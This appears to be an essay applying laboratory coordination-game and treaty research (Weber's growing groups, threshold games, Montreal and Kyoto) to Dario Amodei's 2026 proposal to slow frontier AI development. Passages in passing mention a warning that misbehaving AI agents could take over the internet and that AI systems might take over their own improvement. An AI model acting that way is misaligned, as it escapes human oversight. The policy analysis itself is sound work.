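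Penalties are the largest gap, because a developer that would gain by racing needs a stronger reason to keep its word than the laboratory players did. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now wants a law that would require audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules.

### The obstacle of competition law

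The remedy that worked in groups of nine was for every member to announce a plan and then stick to it. Companies that do this with their production levels can be forming an illegal cartel. A joint promise to delay new models could look similar, even if the companies made it for safety.

ABC News reported that Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. This is reasonable for steps that each company can take alone, such as letting in evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing that without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then said it would follow.

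A company can't solve the problem of pace by slowing down alone, because it bears the full burden of delay with no promise that its rivals will slow down too. Amodei therefore wants the American government to help the leading companies coordinate.

Official encouragement does not necessarily make an agreement between rivals legal. To be safe, the companies would need Congress to exempt the agreement from antitrust law, or the competition authorities to state clearly that they would not object to it. Congress could also set the limits itself, and then the companies would not need an agreement.

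## Can a large cooperative group be grown from a small one?

Large groups can sometimes reach high effort if they start as pairs and add members slowly, as long as each newcomer knows how well the group has done so far. In the main experiment on this, three of nine groups kept the highest effort as they grew from two members to twelve. No group that started with twelve members did. Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI development also starts with one company and spreads outwards, but developers that have not joined can keep racing in the meantime.

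### From two players to twelve

Weber wanted to explain why large firms can coordinate even though large groups in the laboratory almost never do. One possible reason is that few firms start large. A small group of founders can learn to rely on one another, and later recruits can see what the founders expect of them.

To test this, Weber brought together twelve students in each session and paid them 40 cents less per round than in the Texas A&M experiments. If all the players chose 7, each earned 90 cents, and if all chose 1, each earned 30 cents. Anyone who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

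Two students played first. The others joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone received at the start. On the most common schedule, the pair played five rounds alone and then four more with a third person. The group reached twelve students after seventeen rounds and played five more rounds at that size. Students received a fixed payment for the rounds they sat out.

In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the same room as the players and saw the group minimum after every round, and the players knew this. In three other sessions, the waiting students sat elsewhere and learned nothing about the earlier rounds. Five more groups had twelve players from the start.

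| | Started with twelve | Grew, newcomers saw the history | Grew, newcomers did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Groups with a minimum of 1 in the fourth round with twelve players | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups with a minimum between 3 and 5 in that round | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Groups with a minimum of 7 in that round | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| People who chose 7 in that round | 5% | 30% | 0% |

Of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the history, three still had a minimum of 7 when they reached twelve members, and kept it for at least two rounds. Two more held steady, one at 5 and the other at 3. A sixth reached twelve with a minimum of 4 but soon fell to 1, and the remaining three had already fallen to 1 by the time they reached twelve. All five groups that started with twelve eventually fell to 1, including the one that was still at 4 in the fourth round.

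Slow growth also delayed the failures. Every group in the history sessions that ended at the lowest level stayed above it until it had at least nine members. Five of the nine groups were still at 7 when they had six members. By contrast, none of the ten groups that started with six members in Weber's compilation of earlier results reached 7. The success at six may matter more for AI than the failures in larger groups, because the number of developers near the frontier is closer to six than to twelve.

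The experiment was small, and the differences in the table were not statistically significant at the 5% level when Weber counted each group as a single observation. The three groups that kept a minimum of 7 are still striking, because no earlier experiment with this game had produced a group of twelve at that level.

### Why newcomers need to know the history

The three groups whose newcomers had not seen the history each reached 7 as pairs, but all three had dropped below 7 by the time they had four members, and to 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 the first time they played, so the decline was not due to one careless person.

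Weber explains the difference with a model that extends Crawford's account of learning to groups that grow. After the first round, each player's choice is

(1 − b) × own last effort + b × last group minimum + a random error,

where b is between 0 and 1. A newcomer who knows the history starts with the effort they would have chosen without it, and then moves towards the latest minimum in the same way. For example, suppose b is 0.5 and the group is at 7. A newcomer whose first instinct is to choose 5 will choose about 6 after seeing the history, but about 5 without it.

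The random errors represent people's doubts about one another, and they shrink with experience. If their variance halves every round, a typical error after four rounds is a quarter of its original size. Informed newcomers do not stop the errors from shrinking, but an uninformed newcomer makes everyone's errors larger, because the existing members no longer know what to expect either.

Weber proves that a group grown by adding only informed newcomers tends to have a higher minimum in every round than a group that starts at the final size. The growing group starts with an advantage because the lowest of two choices is usually higher than the lowest of twelve. It keeps this advantage because it never has more members than the other group and its members never make larger errors. The same reasoning shows that slower growth does better than faster growth.

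The proof does not guarantee that a growing group will stay at a high level. In the example, the newcomer who chooses 6 lowers the group's minimum to 6, and the others then start to lower their effort too. The model also cannot explain how the first two players reach 7, because nothing in it except random errors raises effort above the starting choices.

The successful groups in the experiment therefore did better than we would expect from this example. Their newcomers must have chosen 7 almost every time. If each of ten newcomers has a 90% chance of joining without lowering the minimum, a group will grow from two members to twelve without a drop about 35% of the time, which is close to the three in nine that Weber observed.

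### How fast to grow

Drops in the minimum often coincided with newcomers joining, even when the newcomers knew the group's history. Weber counted 34 drops across the growing groups, and 24 of them happened in a round when somebody joined.

One group seemed to learn to expect this. Its minimum fell by about one step each time it grew, and several members began lowering their effort in advance. If an agreement weakens its rules to attract each new member, its existing members could similarly start to plan for the next weakening.

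In a separate experiment, Weber let a participant manage each group and decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and their groups' minimums fell. Two started over and grew their groups more slowly, reaching twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that waiting until the group meets certain conditions may work better than following a fixed timetable, though two successes are not much evidence.

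Success could also end suddenly. In four of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the history, the minimum dropped in the last round or two, including two of the three groups that had reached twelve members with a minimum of 7. Weber thinks some people may have wanted to do better than the others, or expected others to cut their effort. AI developers might behave the same way if they came to believe the next model would decide the race.

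### Newcomers from failed groups

Weber's newcomers had no bad experience of the game before they joined. In a later experiment (2017), Timothy Salmon and Roberto Weber studied the harder problem of how an efficient group can absorb people from groups that have done worse.

Weber's earlier model suggests why this is harder. Someone whose last group was stuck at 1 may expect the same again. If they are first inclined to choose 1 and then move halfway towards a minimum of 7, they choose only 4. A core group would then need to offer more convincing proof of its success, or admit fewer people at a time. But the success of the Texas A&M pairs shows that people can recover from a failed group.

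AI companies that have raced one another for years are more like people from failed groups than like Weber's newcomers. A few months of restraint by one or two companies may not change their expectation that rivals will keep racing.

### Raising the stakes step by step

A group can also keep the same members and ask more of them over time. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *One Step at a Time*, using a game where success required everyone to contribute. The required contribution was high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually for the rest. Groups whose requirement rose gradually coordinated best once it reached the high level.

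Small steps help because each success is evidence that the other players are dependable, and you lose little if a step fails. Suppose you are in a group of five and think each of the other four has an 80% chance of being dependable. An undependable player joins in only half the time. At first, the chance that all four will join is 66%. It rises to 80% after one success, 89% after two and 94% after three. If the full contribution is worthwhile only when you are 90% sure that all four will join, it makes sense to wait until three smaller rounds have succeeded.

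This gradual approach assumes that people behave the same way when the stakes rise. A company that admits outside inspectors has shown it will accept a fairly minor commitment, but not that it will delay a model worth billions of dollars. The steps have to become demanding enough to give some evidence of how companies will act at the final one.

### From one company to the major powers

Amodei's September 2026 plan expands both the group and the demands on its members. It starts with outside evaluators at Anthropic, moves to limits on the pace of AI development across the democratic world, and then to agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

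OpenAI was the first to join. On the day Amodei published the plan, Sam Altman replied with the same promise about evaluators, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), but this did not commit SpaceX to anything.

By the end of the month, six companies had joined the White House Accord, which encourages similar outside checks. The group had grown from one to six before any member had a record for the others to examine. Weber's managers also made the mistake of growing their groups too fast. However, the accord requires much less than a slowdown, so its members risked less by joining.

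In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. The law he proposed would cover audits, evaluators, risk assessments, the overall pace of frontier development, and speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving themselves.

| | Weber's successful groups | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|
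| Starting point | Two people who had reached 7 together | One company making a promise alone |
| Growth | Nearly always one newcomer at a time, on a schedule everyone knew | No fixed dates or order |
| What newcomers can check | The minimum in every earlier round | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
| What outsiders do | Sit and wait | Keep developing AI |
| Whether newcomers can refuse | No | Yes |

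AI companies and governments may also lack the time to expand an agreement gradually, as Weber's results suggest they should, or to start over after a failure. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a group of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

### What the first members gain while they wait

The ten students who had not yet joined could not harm the first two, so the pair could earn the full 90 cents each from the beginning. In a dangerous AI race, however, the choices of developers outside the agreement affect those inside it.

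Suppose the waiting students had all been choosing 1 and their choices had affected the group minimum. Each founder who chose 7 would have lost 30 cents a round, which is 60 cents worse than choosing 1. After the seventeen rounds it took to reach twelve members, each founder would have been $10.20 behind. Once everyone was choosing 7, each founder would have earned 60 cents a round more than if everyone chose 1, so breaking even would have taken another seventeen rounds, but Weber's groups played only five rounds at full size.

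A small core is therefore hard to sustain if its members get no benefit until everybody joins. A lab that slows down can lose ground if another keeps advancing (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026). Anthropic took on this risk when it delayed training its next frontier model until at least January 2027.

Some safety measures bring benefits straight away. When accidents at different developers are independent, two careful developers reduce the total danger even if four others change nothing. Outside evaluators may also find faults that would have cost the company money. Starting with a small group and expanding it suits these measures better than it suits preventing a catastrophe that any one developer could cause alone.

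### Can the core keep its lead?

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers keep their old pace. The Chinese developers will catch up after twelve months, during which the Americans will make six months' worth of progress. If the Americans slow down by only a quarter, their lead will last twenty-four months, during which they will make eighteen months' worth of progress. In both cases they gain six months of extra time, the same as their original lead, so slowing down more gently does not gain them any more extra time before their rivals catch up.

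Amodei hopes for one or two extra years, but most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. If American companies slowed down enough to gain that much time, they would lose their lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. EconoTimes reports that Amodei favours measures that could also slow other countries, such as chip export controls and limits on distillation.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expects the plan to benefit China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the work, compute can increasingly substitute for people. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which would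 help the United States speed up again if it had to.

This argument is stronger for the United States as a whole than for any one company. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot. If five American labs split the country's compute equally, a nine-to-one lead would shrink to 1.8 to one for each lab against a single Chinese project. Export controls might also fail while the Americans were holding back.

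The core may not need to stay in first place, however. Amodei says a company that isn't the leader can still persuade others to copy its safety practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard for the lead. If Amodei is right, the first members would also sacrifice less, since they could lose some of their lead and still attract newcomers.

### Will the newcomers want to join?

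Weber's students gained by joining a successful group, and had no choice about joining. China might see less benefit in joining an agreement that American companies designed. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

Amodei's November essay supports both cooperating with China on safety and holding firm on US export controls. These aims are in tension because the controls protect the core's lead while it grows, but also signal to China that joining will not make it an equal member. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might race harder to prevent that, which would make the core less safe as the core grew stronger.

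China's refusal could also limit what the earlier members are willing to do. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under that condition, the earlier members can adopt evaluators and speed limits without China, but China, as the last major newcomer, can block a full pause by refusing to join.

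One response is to involve newcomers before the core has settled the rules. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for relying on a coalition of democracies. It proposed a United Nations process on checking frontier AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. This would give newcomers more reason to accept the rules, but it would also mean starting with a large group, which Weber's approach avoids.

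### Who keeps the record?

In Weber's experiment, the person who wrote the minimum on the board had no stake in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators inside AI companies would be so independent. Evaluators who were paid well by the companies' funders would depend on people with a stake in the companies' success. If they instead earned much less than the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the companies. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

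If Karpf is right, rivals would have little reason to believe a good report about a core member. Even if the member had behaved well, the rivals would be in much the same position as the students who waited outside the room.

Karpf also objects to the plan as a whole. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are similarly suspicious of the second step, and call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

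A plan can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer. Even so, a rival that suspects the agreement is a way to protect Anthropic's lead will be less willing to join.

Karpf points out that banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and they face heavy fines for breaking the rules. Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection. In September he called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and his November proposals would put that requirement into federal law. A legal requirement would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators. If a regulator collected the money from the companies and hired the evaluators itself, their pay would no longer depend on the company they were inspecting, although they might still hope to work there later.

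## Is cooperation easier when not everyone is needed?

A group that can succeed without a few of its members is much less likely to fail because of one careless or fearful person. But if everyone shares in the success, each member has some reason to stay out and let the others do the work. Many treaties make joining less risky by binding nobody until enough countries have ratified. A rule like this could help AI developers trust one another, but it would prevent a disaster only if the developers outside the agreement could not cause one by themselves.

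### Eight players out of ten

In a k-of-n stag hunt, cooperation is worthwhile once at least k of the n players join. The strict stag hunt is the case where k equals n.

Suppose you are one of ten players, and each of the other nine independently joins with a probability of 90%. If you join, the chance that all ten take part is only 39%, but the chance that at least eight do is 95%. Lowering the participation threshold from ten to eight therefore turns joining from a poor bet into a good one, even though the other players are no more likely to join.

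| Players who must join, out of ten | Chance that enough others join if each is 90% reliable | Reliability that gives a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 94% |
| 9 | 77% | 85% |
| 8 | 95% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 54% |

A lower threshold can also reverse the effect of group size, so that extra players help if their reliability is above the required share. Suppose 80% of the players must join, however many there are. If each is 90% reliable, the chance that enough others join rises from 95% in a group of ten to more than 99% in a group of a hundred, because the share who join varies less in a large group. Extra players still hurt when their reliability is below the required share. If each is only 75% reliable, the chance falls from 60% to about 16%.

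These figures again assume that players choose independently. If three of the other nine always act together, the chance of reaching eight falls from 95% to 89%, because the hunt fails whenever those three drop out. Several Chinese developers would have the same effect if they all followed their government out of an agreement.

### The temptation to stay out

In a stag hunt, a hunter who stays at home gets no share of the stag. AI safety is often different, because if eight of ten developers are enough to prevent a disaster, the other two are safe even if they do nothing.

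If success requires eight of ten participants, your effort matters only when exactly seven of the other nine join. If each has an independent 90% chance of joining, this happens 17% of the time. When all ten must join, your effort decides the result 39% of the time. So if you value success four times as much as avoiding the effort of joining, you do better by joining when the threshold is ten but by staying out when it is eight. With a threshold of six, your effort would make a difference less than 1% of the time.

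*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) describes three people in a boat that needs two rowers. Each person can rest if both of the others are rowing, but should row if only one of them is.

Their model follows a large population whose members play in random groups of n and tend to copy whoever earns more. Each contributor pays a cost of 1. If fewer than k people in a group contribute, the money is lost. If at least k do, the total grows by a factor of F and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The average gain from contributing is

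(F/n) × (chance that at least k others contribute + k × chance that exactly k − 1 others do) − 1.

Your payment adds only F/n to your own share if enough others have already contributed, but k times as much if the group is one person short, because it then releases everyone's money.

The next table applies this formula to groups of ten. Each entry gives the share of people who contribute in the long run, followed by the share who must contribute at the start for cooperation to survive.

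| Contributors required | F = 5 | F = 8 | F = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100%, from 84% | 100%, from 79% | 100%, from 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 91%, from 67% | 96%, from 59% | 100%, from 54% |
| 5 of 10 | Cooperation dies out | 71%, from 35% | 100%, from 28% |

When F is above 10, each payment returns more than it costs once the group has reached the threshold, so nobody gains by staying out of a successful group. When F is lower, some people stay out. Where cooperation can last, a lower threshold makes it easier to start but leaves more free riders. A lower threshold can even destroy cooperation, as happens when F and the threshold are both 5, because a small group that reaches its threshold releases less money than a large one. This result assumes that benefits grow in proportion to contributions. If five contributors could secure the whole benefit, a low threshold would look better.

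Nobody contributing is also a stable outcome in every case, so these groups still need some initial trust.

The results change if the whole population is a single group. A non-contributor always earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group, so if people copy whoever earns more, contributing dies out whatever the threshold or the benefit. A handful of AI developers would be in this position if each cared only about doing better than its rivals, but not if each cared about its own total gain.

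### Trust and thresholds in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, tested how thresholds affect trust when there is no temptation to free-ride. Most of the 174 participants in their main sessions were students in Frankfurt, and the rest were in Barcelona. In groups of four, seven or ten, people chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid €15 if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. They made all their choices before learning any results. From these choices, Heinemann and colleagues calculated how often a randomly drawn group would succeed. The Frankfurt results for groups of ten are below.

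| Players who must take the risk | Safe payment €1.50 | Safe payment €4.50 | Safe payment €7.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 95% | 88% | 4% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

When all ten people had to take the risk, groups would almost always fail, even though each person gave up only a tenth of the prize. With a threshold of four, groups would reliably succeed even when the alternative was worth half the prize. With a threshold of seven, success depended heavily on the payoffs and on who was playing. For a group of seven with a threshold of five and a safe payment of €7.50, the chance of success was 13% with the Frankfurt participants but 83% with the much smaller Barcelona sample.

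People responded to the share of the group that had to take the risk, but they were about as willing to take it in larger groups as in smaller ones. Yet when everyone had to take the risk and the safe payment was €1.50, the chance of success fell from 37% for four people to 9% for seven and 2% for ten. Most people also underestimated the chance of success when a third of the others had to take the risk, and overestimated it when two thirds or all of them did. If governments make the same mistakes, they may overestimate the chances of agreements that require everyone and underestimate those of agreements that require only a few.

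A group may also recover from failure more easily when it doesn't need everyone. In *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past*, Al-Ubaydli used computer players to give ten groups of three people a bad start in a game where a majority had to choose the risky option. Seven of the ten groups succeeded once they played without the computers. But all six groups that had failed without computer players from the start failed again, perhaps partly because their members disliked risk.

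When free riding is possible, people sometimes compete to stay out of a coalition. In *Not It*, McEvoy let groups of ten decide in real time whether to join one, with everyone able to see who had already joined or refused. Members paid nothing if too few people joined. In theory, the first people to refuse should get a free ride, because the rest must then join or lose the benefit. The coalition succeeded in 96% of trials when three people had to join and in 62% when six did. Most of the first decisions were refusals when six people were needed, but most were to join when only three were.

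Members of the coalition of six also got a worse deal, because McEvoy raised the threshold by making contributions more expensive. The drop from 96% to 62% is therefore not due to the number of members required alone. A powerful AI developer could still use the same tactic by announcing early that it will never accept limits and leaving the others to decide whether to go ahead without it.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

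The groups in these experiments knew how many people had to join. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), some groups did not know how much effort would prevent a catastrophe. In that experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played once in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they planned to buy.

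When groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips, 18 of 20 avoided catastrophe. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

The other 20 groups knew only that the danger point was between 100 and 200. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of them and at least 80% likely in the other four. In groups where only the danger point was uncertain, people promised an average of about 16 chips each but bought about 8.

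When the danger point is known, each person can see that falling one chip short of their share will cost them €15, but when it is uncertain, a missing chip only makes that loss slightly more likely. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents, so buying it is worthwhile only if W is below about 15.8.

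In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Range of possible danger points | Width | Groups that made themselves completely safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
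| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe, while every group in the third row was certain to suffer one. A fairly small increase in uncertainty turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Better information may come too late to restore cooperation fully. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. When players knew that their group had to contribute $120, 90% of groups did so. When they knew only that the required amount was between $0 and $240, 30% of groups reached $120. In another version, a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, and 70% reached $120. The warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups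 in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that received the warning contributed $132, the amount that guaranteed safety.

AI developers face more uncertainty than these players, because nobody knows the odds that a given level of capability or care will prove dangerous. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players did not know the odds. If the results apply to AI developers, research that identifies more precisely which levels are dangerous would do more to help them cooperate than research on how bad a catastrophe would be.

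Developers could also agree on limits of their own, such as the limits on AI capability that OpenAI has proposed. But the students avoided crossing a known danger point because doing so cost each of them €15. Crossing an agreed limit would hurt a developer only if the danger begins there or somebody imposes a penalty.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds its members only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. This removes most of the risk of moving first. In the earlier example, a hare was worth 6 and a successful stag hunt 10. With a clause, hunters who have promised to join keep hunting hare until enough others have promised too. Joining is then worth either 10 or 6, while refusing is worth 6, so joining is never worse, even if all sixteen hunters in a group must take part.

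This works only if members keep their promises once the treaty takes effect. If each might secretly break its promise, the original doubt returns. The clause also does not stop a country from staying out when it expects enough others to join without it.

Countries themselves choose the minimum number of members a treaty needs to take effect. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that would like to free-ride accept a rule that limits their freedom to do so. One reason is that a high minimum makes each country's membership decisive, so a country that refuses to join can stop the treaty from taking effect and lose its benefits.

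McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this by letting players vote on the minimum coalition size before deciding whether to join. When the group did best with everyone in the coalition, coalitions formed most of the time, and most included everyone. When half the group was enough, coalitions formed in only slightly more than half the trials. Even after a group had voted for the most efficient size, a coalition of that size formed only about half the time.

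McEvoy and colleagues think some people blocked a profitable coalition because they disliked paying while others benefited without paying. If an agreement has a clause that protects those who join, it may therefore be easier to get everyone to join than to get half of them. The opposite is true when joining is risky. Each leading AI developer might find a rule that covered all of them more acceptable than one that exempted two competitors.

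Real treaties set the minimum level of participation in several ways. According to McEvoy and colleagues, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals before it could take effect. It took effect in 1989, and every country eventually joined. The minimum alone does not explain this, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

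The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to cover 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, refused to ratify. The other industrialised countries accounted for the remaining 64% or so, so Russia, with about 17%, could block the treaty alone. Kyoto took effect in 2005, soon after Russia ratified, but global emissions kept rising, partly because neither the United States nor China had a binding limit.

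A treaty can also require specific countries to ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all do so. More than 25 years later, it had still not entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, had not ratified it.

### What number would AI need?

An AI agreement could require its members to together hold a certain share of the world's computing power. That share is fairly easy to measure, and the requirement would bring in the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic accounted for 74% of the compute used by the five American labs that Epoch AI covered at the end of 2025, so they could meet a two-thirds requirement for that group without Meta or SpaceXAI. Even a 95% share of the world's compute might leave out a small but highly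 capable developer like Z.ai.

A treaty could also name the states that must join before it takes effect. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a similar situation in climate policy, where the world cannot avoid a danger point unless large emitters such as China and the United States both act. If an AI treaty named these two states, neither would have to restrain its own developers while the other carried on. But each would have a veto, and the treaty would work only if both could control their developers. Amodei's reported condition for a full pause, that it must include China, is similar.

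The requirement could instead cover every developer above a certain level of capability. This comes closest to counting the potential spoilers, but it would need reliable tests of unreleased models, and developers might hide what their models can do. The number of developers covered would also keep growing as others caught up, so an agreement that started with full membership would soon be incomplete unless newcomers had to join on reaching that level.

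The number of members an agreement needs to take force does not change how many developers must cooperate to prevent the harm. Suppose ten developers could each cause a catastrophe alone, and an agreement takes force once eight have joined. If each independently joins with a probability of 90%, the agreement will take force 93% of the time, but all ten will join only 35% of the time. In 62.5% of the cases where the agreement takes force, at least one developer will still be outside it. If two developers stay out and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 36%, even if the eight members add no risk.

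Such an agreement could make things worse if governments took its success as a reason to relax, or if the members gave up their lead to less careful developers. It could still be worth having for harms that add up, such as independent accidents.

One treaty could set different minimum numbers of members for different duties. Members could start sharing safety research and admitting inspectors once a few developers had joined, since these steps help even if others stay out. A pause would burden members, so it could wait until every known spoiler had joined, and members could have the right to withdraw if a new spoiler appeared and refused to take part.

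## Can a coalition protect itself from those who stay out?

A coalition can protect itself if it can keep outsiders from sharing in its success, or deny them something they need to do harm. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows that a credible threat to cut off trade can help bring countries in. For AI, advanced chips are the most useful thing to withhold, but withholding them may give a large rival more reason to build its own than to join.

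### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

There is no world government to force countries to honour a treaty, so staying in has to be in each member's interest. Economists call a coalition self-enforcing, or stable, if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten countries share a benefit such as clean air. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes q units of effort gives up q²/2. A country acting alone stops at one unit, because a second would mean giving up another 1.5 to gain only 1. Each member of a coalition of k countries also counts the benefit to the other members, so it makes k units of effort.

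| Countries in the coalition | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country would drop from 15.5 to 14 by joining, so the coalition stops at three. All ten would be much better off together, with 50 each, but any one of them could then get 81.5 by leaving. It would save 49.5 in effort and lose only 18 in benefits.

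The coalition of three achieves about 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, a stable coalition would still have no more than three members and would achieve only about 0.1%. As the number of countries grows, full cooperation becomes more valuable, but it also demands more effort from each member, which increases the reward for leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two different models and similarly concluded that such agreements can do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource.

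### What changes in a weakest-link game

In the example above, efforts add up, but in a weakest-link game, a country that leaves and cuts its effort also lowers its own result. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, apply this to the control of infectious disease. If all countries have the same costs and benefits, none of them wants to free-ride, and they need a treaty only to coordinate.

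The problem is harder when countries or companies have different costs and benefits. Suppose the least careful of three AI developers sets a common safety level, Q, and matching it costs each developer Q²/2. The first developer values each unit of safety at 2, the second at 6 and the third at 7. The first stops at 2, and the others can do no better than match it. Raising the common level to 5 would increase their total payoff from 24 to 37.5, but the first developer's own payoff would fall from 2 to −2.5.

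The first developer will therefore refuse, and an agreement between the other two achieves nothing without it. Caparrós and Finus show that a coalition able to raise the common level is stable only if its members compensate those who would lose. But they also find that a large agreement is not necessarily harder to sustain than a small one. A coalition of two can do more good than a coalition of nine if only the smaller one includes the weakest link.

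### Making it costly to stay out

Members can also make staying out less attractive. In the example with ten countries, suppose each member can reduce each outsider's payoff by 4, for instance by restricting trade. A country facing a coalition of nine would then get 45.5 by staying out and 50 by joining. Joining is also better at every earlier stage, so all ten countries join and no outsiders are left to penalize.

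The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" on this principle in 2015. Its members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In Nordhaus's model, even small tariffs could hold a large coalition together.

The Montreal Protocol used a narrower threat, a ban on trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. The treaty's designers also planned to ban products made using the chemicals, but experts found this was not feasible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough.

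Countries believed the threat of a trade ban because carrying it out would have helped the members. Without a ban, production of the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The problem was also unusually easy to solve because ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell if a treaty stops them from building their most profitable product.

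My example assumed that punishing outsiders doesn't hurt the coalition, but a trade ban usually hurts both sides. Barrett points out that more severe threats tend to be less believable, and that outsiders may retaliate if they think the agreement is unfair. Members that break the rules must face the same penalties as outsiders, or countries will join simply to avoid the penalties. But members that expect to be penalized may weaken the rules.

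It also matters who carries out the punishment. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period as a condition of signing up again. By contrast, when the United States imposed illegal steel tariffs in 2002, World Trade Organization rules let the European Union prepare tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida citrus fruit. The United States backed down before they took effect. A promise by an AI developer to make up for a broken limit later would resemble the Kyoto penalty.

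### Choosing and expelling members in the laboratory

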